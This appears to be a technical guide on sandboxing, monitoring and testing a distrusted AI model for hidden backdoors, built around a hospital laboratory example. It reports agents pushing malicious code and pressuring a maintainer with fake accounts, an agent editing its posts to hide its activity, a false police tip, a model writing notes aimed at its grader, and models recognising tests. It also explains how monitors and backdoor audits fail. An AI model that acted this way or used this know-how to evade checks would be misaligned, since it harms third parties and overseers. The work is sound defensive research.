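| Real | The model, the harness and the commands for reading and editing files, which work on files inside the sandbox |
| Fake | The mail server, the emails, the clinic, its patients and every password |
| Withheld | Any route to a real mailbox, the staff's own accounts, the grading rules and the laboratory's name |

When the assistant sends a message, the fake mail server records it, confirms it and delivers it to nobody. Ye and colleagues keep such records outside the agent's view, along with a trace of the agent's actions and a snapshot of the files at the end. They bring in the grading material only after the agent has finished. But an agent can leave a program running that keeps changing its work after time is up. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build AI tools for biology, therefore stops all the agent's processes before grading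 begins.

*ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates test environments automatically, grades agents from the server's records, so an assistant that claims to have answered every email gets no credit for replies it never sent. The system also makes a quarter of requests to its simulated services fail at random. In the clinic test, such failures would show whether the assistant tries again or looks for a forbidden way around the problem. The failures should be temporary, though. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways and may go beyond the limits of the test.

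### Keeping live credentials away from the model

The passwords have to be fake because an agent can reveal anything it can read. METR (2026) reports that in March a fault switched off the login check on a researcher's personal cloud machine, and an outsider gained access to the AI agents the researcher was running there. The machine held an API key, a password that lets a program use a hosted model at the key owner's expense. The intruder asked an agent for the key and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work uses a lot of credits and the key had no spending limit. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

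That agent gave up the key because someone asked for it, but a hostile model might look for one unprompted. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep API keys outside the test environment. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes a way to do this for OpenClaw, in which the harness holds only placeholder keys and a separate proxy adds the real key for each destination.

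The proxy hides the key, but the agent can still use whatever access the key provides. The laboratory should therefore open a separate account for the test, with few permissions and a low spending limit, and use a key from that account. If something goes wrong, staff can close the account without interrupting anyone's work.

The laboratory should invent its patient records too. Removing the names from real records is not enough, because a rare diagnosis and a date of birth may still identify somebody. Believable records take time to write, but leaking them would not harm any patient.

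### Decoy credentials

Some of the fake passwords can also trigger an alarm. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI safety requires controllable agents, describes planting decoy files in each container to see whether an agent tries to collect credentials or send data out. The laboratory could leave a password for an invented billing server in the clinic's folder. A small program on the private network would imitate that server and alert staff to any login.

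Opening the file is weak evidence, because an assistant looking for calendar requests may read every file in the folder. Logging in is stronger evidence, because the task has nothing to do with billing. But an honest, overeager model might still try the password, so the instructions should forbid using any system the task doesn't mention.

Anthropic recommends phrasing limits on a model's access as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. It thinks a false claim of no access may have led models in an outside company's test to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

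If each run has its own decoy password, an alarm also shows which run caused it. The absence of an alarm proves little, because a capable model may recognise a decoy and leave it alone.

### Test questions and the evaluator's name

A developer who obtains the test questions can train the next version of the model to answer them well, and a model that finds the answers during a test can copy them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for such answers. *ReproBAIT* keeps its test data and scoring program in a separate container that the agent can't reach.

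Evaluators also restrict what their own staff can see. METR (2026) lets researchers view transcripts only from models they are authorised to work with. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the results. NIST suggests that evaluators who cannot share transcripts describe the test configurations and explain how they looked for cheating.

The evaluator's name is worth hiding because a backdoor could make a model behave well whenever it sees that name, and so pass all of the evaluator's tests. In UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first, it could reach nothing outside the sandbox except internal proxies that connected it to language models. After each round, the researchers tried to close the leaks, then prompted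 it again.

The remedies below follow Pignati (2026), in *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping*, except for the one on hardware.

| What the agent learned | Where the information was | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's name | Domain names in network settings and security certificates | Generic names, and rules that force all traffic through a proxy |
| An employee's full name | A username in the container's network settings | Generic names |
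| How AISI's systems connect to language models | The agent's own configuration files | A proxy that adds the real credentials |
| A timeline of AISI's research | The names of over a thousand fine-tuned models, which a model service listed on request | Allowing requests for text but not for the list of models |
| The cloud provider and type of hardware | Hardware identifiers and version numbers | Hard to remove completely, since ordinary programs read them too |

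The agent learned all of this without breaking out of its container. AISI's first proxy failed to hide the organisation's name, and AISI then had to block routes that bypassed the proxy. The researchers had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do so during ordinary work. But a developer who wanted to recognise evaluators could train a model to investigate its environment.

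AISI warns that removing every clue may not help, because an empty environment can suggest a test. The hospital laboratory could invent a small software company and use its name for the machines, accounts and certificates. Before installing the distrusted model, the laboratory could have a trusted model explore the sandbox, as OpenClaw did. It could then fix anything that reveals the laboratory's identity.

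Error messages can reveal the test too. When METR's platform refuses a request for web search, the message names the rejected tool but not the security setting responsible, because the model under test might be reading it.

### Treating the model's output as hostile input

Everything the assistant writes may eventually reach a program or a person outside the sandbox, so the laboratory should treat it as untrusted. Code is the most obvious danger because the laboratory has to run the repaired calendar to grade it, and the grading machine also holds the correct answers. *ReproBAIT* grades submitted tools in a container with no network connection. The submitted code runs under an account that cannot read the answers, and final scoring starts only after that code has stopped. The researchers also compare hashes of the files from before and after to catch changes.

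A file can do harm without being run if another program reads its settings from it. AISI warns that an agent with write access to a single folder on the host could change the settings of later tests to give them more privileges. Inspect therefore blocks such access from Docker sandboxes by default. Evaluators can copy the input files into the sandbox instead.

Inspect also limits how much output a command can return, normally to 10 megabytes. If a command produces more, the built-in sandboxes keep only the end and report no error, so the log may be missing important earlier output. AISI advises evaluators who need the full output to have the command write it to a file.

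Programmers often read logs in a web browser. If the log viewer treats the assistant's text as part of the web page, the browser may run a script hidden in that text. The script would run on a connected machine where the programmer is logged in to other systems. An image can also leak data, because the browser requests it from whatever address the assistant wrote. Web developers prevent both by displaying untrusted text as plain characters and blocking scripts and outside content.

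A log viewer can also expose the evaluator's data to outsiders. An independent security researcher found and reported a bug in METR's public transcript viewer that could have given access to unpublished results, including some sensitive model data that was in the database by mistake. METR found no sign that attackers had discovered the bug, and now runs its public services separately from its internal systems.

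An automated grader is a language model that reads the assistant's work and scores it, so the assistant can try to raise its score by writing text aimed at the grader. In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic did not want this behaviour, so it undid three days of training and changed the training environments. A hostile developer could encourage the behaviour instead.

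The main safeguard is to leave as little as possible to the grader's judgement. Ye and colleagues use fixed rules for anything a program can check, such as whether the agent took a forbidden action. An agent that breaks one of these rules scores zero for the whole task. A language model judges only open-ended qualities, such as how well a text is written. When a language model was the only judge, it missed 44 percent of the safety violations that the combined method found. Nobody had built the tested models to fool a grader, so a hostile model might hide more violations.

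The grader also needs protection. NCC Group, a security company, advises that an agent exposed to untrusted input should lose access to powerful tools and API keys. A grader only has to read a text and return a score, so it needs neither. The laboratory can also delete the comments from the assistant's code and run the grader again. If the security score changes, the comments probably influenced the grader.

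Human readers can be persuaded too. During UK AISI's July 2026 tests, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The hospital laboratory's assistant can't contact strangers from its sandbox, but it can write to the programmer who reads its reports, perhaps giving a plausible reason for needing internet access.

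METR's strict isolation level offers some protection, because the evaluator has to list the permitted sites before the run starts. The laboratory could require a second person, who has not read the assistant's messages, to approve any change to that list. It could also have somebody review the assistant's code without seeing the explanation that came with it.

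## Monitoring a run and stopping it

The hospital laboratory has now limited what its assistant can reach, but somebody still has to watch what the assistant does within those limits. For high-risk tests, METR recommends that a person review the model's tool calls as they happen and have the power to end the run. Programs can do part of this review, but both they and the person need a reliable record.

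### What to record

If the assistant runs the appointment calendar's automatic tests, the evaluation program records a single command. But that command may start dozens of other programs, one of which could open the password file and look up an outside address. The laboratory needs records from several places to see this.

| Record | What it contains | Where to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Every text the model received and every reply, with the settings and the hashes of the model's files | The evaluation program |
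| Tool calls | Each request, its time and the result | The evaluation program |
| Processes and files | Programs that started, and files that they created, changed or deleted | The host, and disk snapshots from before and after the run |
| Network attempts | Name lookups, destinations and amounts of data, including refused attempts | The name server, firewall and proxy outside the sandbox |

AISI's Inspect already keeps detailed logs of each evaluation, so the laboratory mainly has to set up logging for processes, files and network traffic. All of these logs should take their timestamps from a clock outside the sandbox. If the laboratory is testing the model with a false date, the sandbox's own clock may be months off, and staff could not match a command with the network request it caused.

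### Keeping the record out of the model's reach

A model that can edit the record of its actions can hide what it did. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case from the July 2026 hacking test. An agent had submitted malicious code to an open-source project, and somebody on GitHub publicly challenged it. The agent then edited its earlier posts, which it could do because they came from its own account, to make its activity look harmless. AISI still had its own transcripts of the test and used them to establish what had happened.

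The laboratory's evaluation program should send each log entry to the results store immediately, and the store should accept new entries but refuse to change or delete old ones. A logging program inside the sandbox can add detail, but a hostile model may tamper with it, as malware does, so an empty log from that program doesn't show that nothing happened. If the records from outside the sandbox stop arriving, the run should pause until somebody finds out why.

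### Watching live and reading afterwards

A monitor that checks an action before the harness carries it out can prevent harm. Anthropic has built one that looks for models that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Reading the transcripts a week after a run can reveal harm, but it is too late to stop it. It is still worth doing, because reviewers can compare many runs and search for behaviour that nobody anticipated. UK AISI publishes free tools for this, including Transect, which *Updates on AISI's work* describes as a way to follow an agent's work and check one's interpretation against the transcript.

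Two cases from 2026 show what happens without good live monitoring. In one, Anthropic was testing its own models, and in the other, AISI was testing models from companies that cooperate with it, so neither involved a distrusted developer.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

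Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved killing. On July 18, the model submitted an invented eyewitness account. The submission was in Anthropic's own test logs for 72 days before the company found it on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The tip did little damage because the police system marked it as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

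Even a deliberate search of old logs can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January, which it could do only because it had kept the transcripts.

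UK AISI detected its own incident much faster, though partly by luck. Data transfers through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, alerted its security team three days after the unsanctioned actions began. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. But the alert came from general network monitoring, and UK AISI had no monitoring on the test itself. It thinks purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing it.

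The alert concerned one agent, but in the review that followed, AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs of the challenge, which it had given to seven models. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. AISI then searched its older evaluations, close to four million messages according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

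### Rules, models and people as monitors

The simplest monitor is a list of fixed rules, such as "stop the run if anyone logs in with a decoy password". Rules work instantly and no explanation from the model can change them, but somebody has to think of each bad action in advance. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. A monitor with the same rules might well have let the police tip through, because submitting an ordinary form doesn't obviously break any of them. Rules also raise false alarms when harmless actions match them, such as ordinary software checking for updates.

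A second language model can judge an action in context, so it would have a better chance of seeing that a false witness statement to the police is wrong. It can also read far more than a person can. But it may believe the tested model's explanations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces a long technical study of this problem, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The study found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on weak evidence, that its targets were simulated. For instance, it concluded that a project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

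According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded that its monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look justified. A model may also not mention the danger at all. When the researchers reran the AISI scenario in simulation with several models, the written reasoning considered harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. They warn that written reasoning will become less reliable as evidence if future models justify their actions in the same way. The laboratory's monitor should therefore judge the recorded commands and their effects, whatever reasons the assistant gives for them.

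People understand what a test is for and can ask a colleague when something looks odd. In AISI's incident, a human maintainer recognised the malicious code and rejected it, despite pressure from the agent's fake accounts. But people are slow and expensive, and a programmer who has approved 300 harmless commands in an afternoon may not read the next one carefully. Automated tests also often run overnight, when people are asleep.

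It is hard to know how much any monitor misses. For a study of cheating in its evaluations, UK AISI adjusted an automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tried it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor could still miss cases, so AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. I would trust such an estimate less for a distrusted model, because the developer may have trained it to misbehave in ways unlike any of the examples.

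The laboratory can at least test the alarm by having a programmer upload an invented patient record from the sandbox.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the assistant takes 100,000 actions during the evaluation and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

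| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

The chance that a given alarm is true is

$$
\frac{0.9\times 10}{0.9\times 10+0.01\times 99{,}990}\approx 0.009
$$

or a little under 1 percent. If a programmer needs five minutes to check each alarm, the roughly 1,009 alarms will take 84 hours, about two working weeks. After the first few hundred false ones, the programmer may well start dismissing them without looking.

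A monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true, because the 1,000 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would leave about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would then be true.

Another option is to have a slower, more careful monitor check only the flagged actions. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones would reach the programmer, but about 2 harmful actions would be missed instead of 1. Real monitors tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so the gain would probably be smaller. Anthropic used two stages when it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search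 found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The false alarm rate also determines what an alarm should do. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions and stops the run at every alarm, it will interrupt about 63 percent of harmless runs that are 100 actions long. The laboratory should let only its most specific alarms, such as a login with a decoy password, stop a run automatically. Less certain alarms can be queued for a person to review, and the riskiest actions can wait for that person's approval.

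Harmful actions are easier to detect when they come in clusters. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and one alert was enough to uncover it. A monitor that misses one action may still catch the next, unless whatever caused the first miss also applies to the second.

### From the alarm to the restart

Suppose the assistant logs in to the decoy billing server at two in the morning. The alarm should go to a named person who is allowed to stop the test without asking anyone. The laboratory should decide beforehand which alarms require a stop, since a tired employee will be tempted to let an expensive run finish. Weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's on-call staff let a run continue after a warning.

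The next step is to pause the run by cutting the sandbox's network connection and freezing the virtual machine with its memory intact. METR's platform has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that tears it down immediately. If the assistant is harming somebody, staff should use whichever method is fastest. Otherwise, freezing the machine is better because deleting the sandbox may destroy evidence.

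Related runs have to stop too. AISI ended all its runs of the test, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. One agent had left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so stopping only the agent that set off the alarm would have let the others continue.

Staff can then save the memory, the disk and all the logs, record their hashes, and examine copies on a separate machine. A complete transcript also lets them run experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced the earlier conversation with a summary, as is normal in long tests, and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued with simulated tools and no internet access. Even with 16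 such additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The hospital laboratory therefore can't settle the matter by asking its assistant whether it would steal a password. The laboratory would learn more by restoring the saved state and rerunning the task many times, with the login page changed or the decoy removed. This method is also limited if the model recognises the simulation, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it did so too often.

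Before restarting, the laboratory should rebuild everything the assistant could have touched. It should restore the sandbox from a clean snapshot, restore the package server, change the passwords, and check the model files against their recorded hashes. The snapshot will still contain the original fault, so the laboratory also has to find out how the assistant got as far as it did and close that route before restarting. A small trial run can then show whether the repair works and the alarms still go off.

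### Telling the people affected

If the assistant reached systems outside the laboratory, the owners of those systems need to know quickly, because they may have to change passwords or remove malicious code. The laboratory can notify them before it has worked out whether the behaviour was deliberate. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. Anthropic notified each government agency whose website was involved in its October cases and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

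Deciding whether to tell the developer is harder. AISI and Anthropic investigated the Mythos 5 incident together, under an agreement that let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts. A larger group saw versions without the sensitive details, and AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review. A distrusted developer could use such transcripts to learn the test questions and which actions set off an alarm. The hospital laboratory would do better to take its transcripts to an independent evaluator or a government agency first, and to give the developer only what it needs to protect other users.

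## Testing behaviour for hidden triggers

A monitor can only flag what the assistant does during the test. If the assistant has a backdoor and the trigger never comes up, the logs will look like those of an honest model. The hospital laboratory therefore has to search for triggers, and the simplest way is to send the assistant many different inputs and examine the answers.

### What a run of clean tests proves

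Suppose the trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of the inputs the laboratory draws from, and the model visibly misbehaves whenever it occurs. As with rare behaviour in repeated runs, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is

$$
(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}
$$

If one input in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 tests have about a 99 percent chance of missing it. A 95 percent chance of at least one hit requires ln(20)/*p* tests, where *p* is the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger, or about 3 million tests in this case. If one input in a thousand contains the trigger, finding it takes 1,000 tests on average, and 2,996 for a 95 percent chance, as Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*.

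If *n* tests find no misbehaviour, the same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour, *p*. The laboratory can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would produce *n* clean results less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the model probably misbehaves on fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs. If the hospitals send 100,000 requests a month, the model could still give about 30 bad answers in that time.

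The 3/*n* limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the trigger is a secret phrase of four words in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10<sup>16</sup> such phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 300 years. A sample of programmers' requests will almost certainly not contain the phrase, so the limit gives no protection against somebody who knows it and can type it on the first day.

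The calculation also assumes that the model always misbehaves when the trigger is present and that reviewers always notice. If the model misbehaves only 70 percent of the time, the laboratory needs about 4.3 million tests instead of 3 million, and more if reviewers miss some of the bad answers.

### The limits of black-box testing

Srivastava, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, asks how well any evaluator can estimate a model's risk from its inputs and outputs alone. The proofs compare a safe model with one that has a backdoor. The main assumptions are that the evaluator never sees inside the model, that the two models behave identically when the trigger is absent, and that their outputs never overlap when it is present.

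Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and δ the larger share in real use. *L* is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. For an evaluator who draws *n* random test inputs, the average error of any estimate, for at least one of the two models, is at least

$$
\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n
$$

Suppose the trigger is a client's name that appears in 10 percent of the hospitals' requests but in only one test input per million. With *L* equal to 1, the true risks of the two models differ by 10 percentage points. After 10,000 tests, there is a 99 percent chance that the evaluator has seen nothing that distinguishes the two models, so any method of estimating the risk will be wrong by about 2.5 points or more on average for at least one of them.

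An evaluator could instead choose each question in light of the earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help in the worst case, when the triggers are scattered over all possible inputs with no pattern. However the evaluator chooses them, *n* questions have at most an *n*ε chance of hitting a trigger. In a third case, the people who deploy the model use a secret key to mark every real input. The model then misbehaves on every real input, but an evaluator without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid mark. This last result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also assumes that the evaluator cannot compute the model's check, so it does not settle what a laboratory with the weights could find.

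These results concern the worst possible models, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. Real triggers often follow a guessable pattern, such as a name or a date. A model with a real backdoor may also occasionally misbehave without the trigger. Directed tests try to exploit these weaknesses.

### Changing one detail at a time

In a paired test, the laboratory sends the same request twice, changing one detail. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this design to agents by changing the location or network address in the agent's instructions, or the language or style of the user's request. It keeps everything else harmless, so that nothing else can explain a change in behaviour.

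The hospital laboratory could run pairs like these on both the suspect model and a trusted one. If both models' behaviour changes in the same way, a backdoor is probably not the reason.

| Detail that changes | Example | Innocent reason for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| User or client | The same login page for two clinics | A clinic's name may suggest special requirements |
| Country or language | The same request in English and in French | The model may simply be worse at one language |
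| Date | The same repair this year and next year | Security certificates expire, so ordinary software fails |
| Earlier conversation | The same request at the start and after 20 others | Models can lose track of details in long conversations |
| Tool result | The same web page with one sentence added | Any model might follow an instruction in that sentence |

When testing for a trigger that depends on the date, the laboratory should change the sandbox's clock and the dates in the prompt and project files together. An agent can read the date in its instructions, get it from the operating system, or infer it from the files. If only one of these changes, the trigger may not activate, and the agent may infer from the contradiction that it is being tested.

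For tests with several turns or tools, both versions should start from a state saved just before the detail that differs between them. Otherwise the two runs may diverge by chance before they reach that detail.

A difference in how the assistant treats two clients can arise by chance. Suppose the assistant writes 100 pairs of login pages, with one page in each pair for each of two clinics, and in nine pairs only one of the two pages is insecure. If eight of the nine insecure pages are for the same clinic, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. But with 20 comparisons of this kind, there is about a 55 percent chance that at least one will be this uneven by chance. The laboratory should therefore repeat any suspicious comparison with new requests before drawing a conclusion.

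Paired tests can check many possible triggers if each is a single detail. Trying every month of the next ten years on five tasks takes only 600 runs. If the trigger is a month combined with one of 200 client names, the same search takes 120,000 runs.

### Backdoors that researchers built

The best-known demonstration that a backdoor can survive attempts to remove it is the 2024 sleeper-agents experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the triggered behaviour could persist through standard safety training, including training on examples of good behaviour, on human feedback, and on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, training on provocative inputs taught the models to recognise their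 triggers more precisely, so they hid the bad behaviour better. The hospital laboratory therefore can't assume that further training will make a distrusted model safe, even if the model does better on the same tests afterwards.

Later researchers used subtler triggers, such as news from after the model's training ended, and moved from harmful text to harmful actions by agents. Some also replaced the fixed response with a general aim. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three Qwen models to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician. The models did this only with users who already held extreme views that favoured the politician. In new conversations that met these conditions, the models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time.

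Lamerton and Roger then audited the models, varying how much the auditor knew beforehand. They used five fixed techniques, including asking the model about its loyalties and writing the start of its answer, and tried each technique 30 times.

| What the auditor knew | Highest success rate of any fixed technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
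| The kind of user who activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name | 17% |

Letting an AI agent conduct the audit did not help auditors who didn't know the politician's name. Even when auditors had full knowledge, the results were hard to interpret. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of the agent's conversations before any loyalty training, because the agent was steering it towards them. Paired tests, in which the researchers swapped in four other politicians, helped with this problem. The fixed techniques produced the behaviour in 4 to 8 percent of attempts with the substitutes, compared with 18 percent with the real politician.

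The models in this study were small by current standards, and the researchers kept the loyalty narrow. A broader loyalty might be easier to find because it would show in more conversations. But the study shows why the laboratory should list names before testing, including those of its clients, its government and the developer's competitors. Agents can then try many variations on each name. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests ways of finding hidden behaviour, gives an investigating agent tools for this. Some of them use a second model to write many prompts at once.

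### Feeding a model its own answers

Another method does not require guessing anything about the trigger. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, start with an ordinary prompt such as "How do I make coffee?" and send the model's answer back to it as the next input. They repeat this up to ten times, each time in a new conversation. They hope the text will drift towards whatever the model learned in its latest training, including the trigger.

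They planted backdoors in six open-weight models and tried this on each one with 20 starting prompts. They ran the same loops on the original, clean models.

| Model | Parameters | Prompts that exposed the backdoor (of 20) | False alarms on the clean model (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 2 |
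| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 |

In total, the loops exposed a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Sending the same prompt ten times exposed a backdoor in one. Hasan and Hossain count five of the six models as detected, but Llama-3.2 is doubtful because its clean version set off more alarms than the backdoored one. Both false alarms came from a keyword check that reacted to harmless mentions of surveillance. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both and still exposed all five models, though they worked this out only after seeing the results.

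The loops probably worked mainly because the backdoors were prominent. When a model receives its own answer as a user's message, it tends to produce something a user might write. In this experiment, 80 percent of the examples in the extra training contained a trigger, so the model often wrote one itself and then reacted to it. Hasan and Hossain put realistic shares at 1 to 3 percent and warn that the method might work much less well there. They also knew in advance what the malicious output would look like. With at most 200 short queries per model, the test is small enough for the laboratory to run anyway, but a clean result would be only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

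### Catching a hidden tool call

An agent with a backdoor can do its job correctly and add a harmful action that it never mentions. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built such agents for *SilentCall*, using Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. If the date in an agent's instructions was in 2026, the agent made the tool call the user needed and another that uploaded the user's credentials. It did this on at least 99.6 percent of requests. When the agent always generated the most likely token, none of its replies mentioned the upload. When the original Qwen models were shown the same call and its result, they mentioned the upload more than 90 percent of the time.

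The test requests came in pairs that differed only in the year. A laboratory that happened to try 2026 would almost certainly have caught the upload on the first request, if it checked the tool calls. One that tried only earlier years would have seen the upload on at most 0.6 percent of requests.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to find the backdoor without knowing the date. One is a monitor that examines each tool call before it runs. A small, fast program first sorts the calls by danger, and a language model then checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the most dangerous ones. On 10,007 calls, the first program alone caught every upload but also flagged 16.35 percent of the harmless calls. Adding the language model cut this to 1.73 percent and added about half a second per call on average. A smaller language model missed two uploads that the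 first program had flagged, so adding a language model can make detection worse.

At that rate, 100,000 actions would still produce about 1,700 false alarms. Every malicious call in the experiment was the same upload, so perfect detection does not show that the monitor would detect other kinds of theft.

Another method is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen. At temperature 2, a token that was 10,000 times less likely than another becomes only 100 times less likely. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave the agents ordinary tasks at this temperature, without the trigger date, the agents made the malicious call on 2 to 4 percent of requests. A model that had received the same training without the malicious examples never made the call in 12,000 trials at high temperature.

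The hospital laboratory could run this test on its own copy of the assistant, and 1,000 requests should produce 20 to 40 malicious calls if its backdoor leaks as much. But those calls would be harder to recognise. The researchers searched for the exact text of their upload, which a clean model had no reason to write, so false alarms were very unlikely. The laboratory would have to use a general monitor and sort through the strange output that high temperatures often produce. Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested a general monitor at high temperatures on other malicious calls.

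Comparing the weights with those of a similar clean model also revealed the backdoor, but standard benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety did not. On one truthfulness test, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. Benchmarks average over many ordinary questions, on which the two models behave almost alike. All these results come from one family of models, one trigger and one malicious call.

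### Models that recognise a test

Because of evaluation awareness, finding the right input may not be enough. If the assistant steals passwords only when it believes the work is real, the laboratory could show it the right client on the right date and still see no theft.

Running more tests can help find a fixed trigger, but it may not overcome evaluation awareness. If the trigger is a client's name, the model misbehaves whenever the name appears, even in an obvious test, so trying more names helps. A model with evaluation awareness recognises tests from clues such as exam-style wording or an empty file system. If all the laboratory's tests share these clues, running more of them won't help, and the 3/*n* limit will apply only to the model's behaviour when it detects a test.

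Models learn to recognise tests during ordinary training. A hostile developer could build on this ability by training the model to misbehave only when it detects no sign of a test. Hiding the evaluator's name would defeat a backdoor that reacts to that name, but it might not work against a model that infers from many small clues that it is being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model records of both and asked questions such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured performance. They calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.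 Companies have since released stronger models, which may be better at this.

The models also often mistook real use for a test. In one part of the study, six models judged real sessions with coding agents, and they called the session a test in about half of their answers. A backdoor that stayed inactive whenever the model suspected a test might therefore fail to activate against many real victims.

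Many standard tests are much easier to recognise than these results suggest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the runs in each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were often as simple as a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py.

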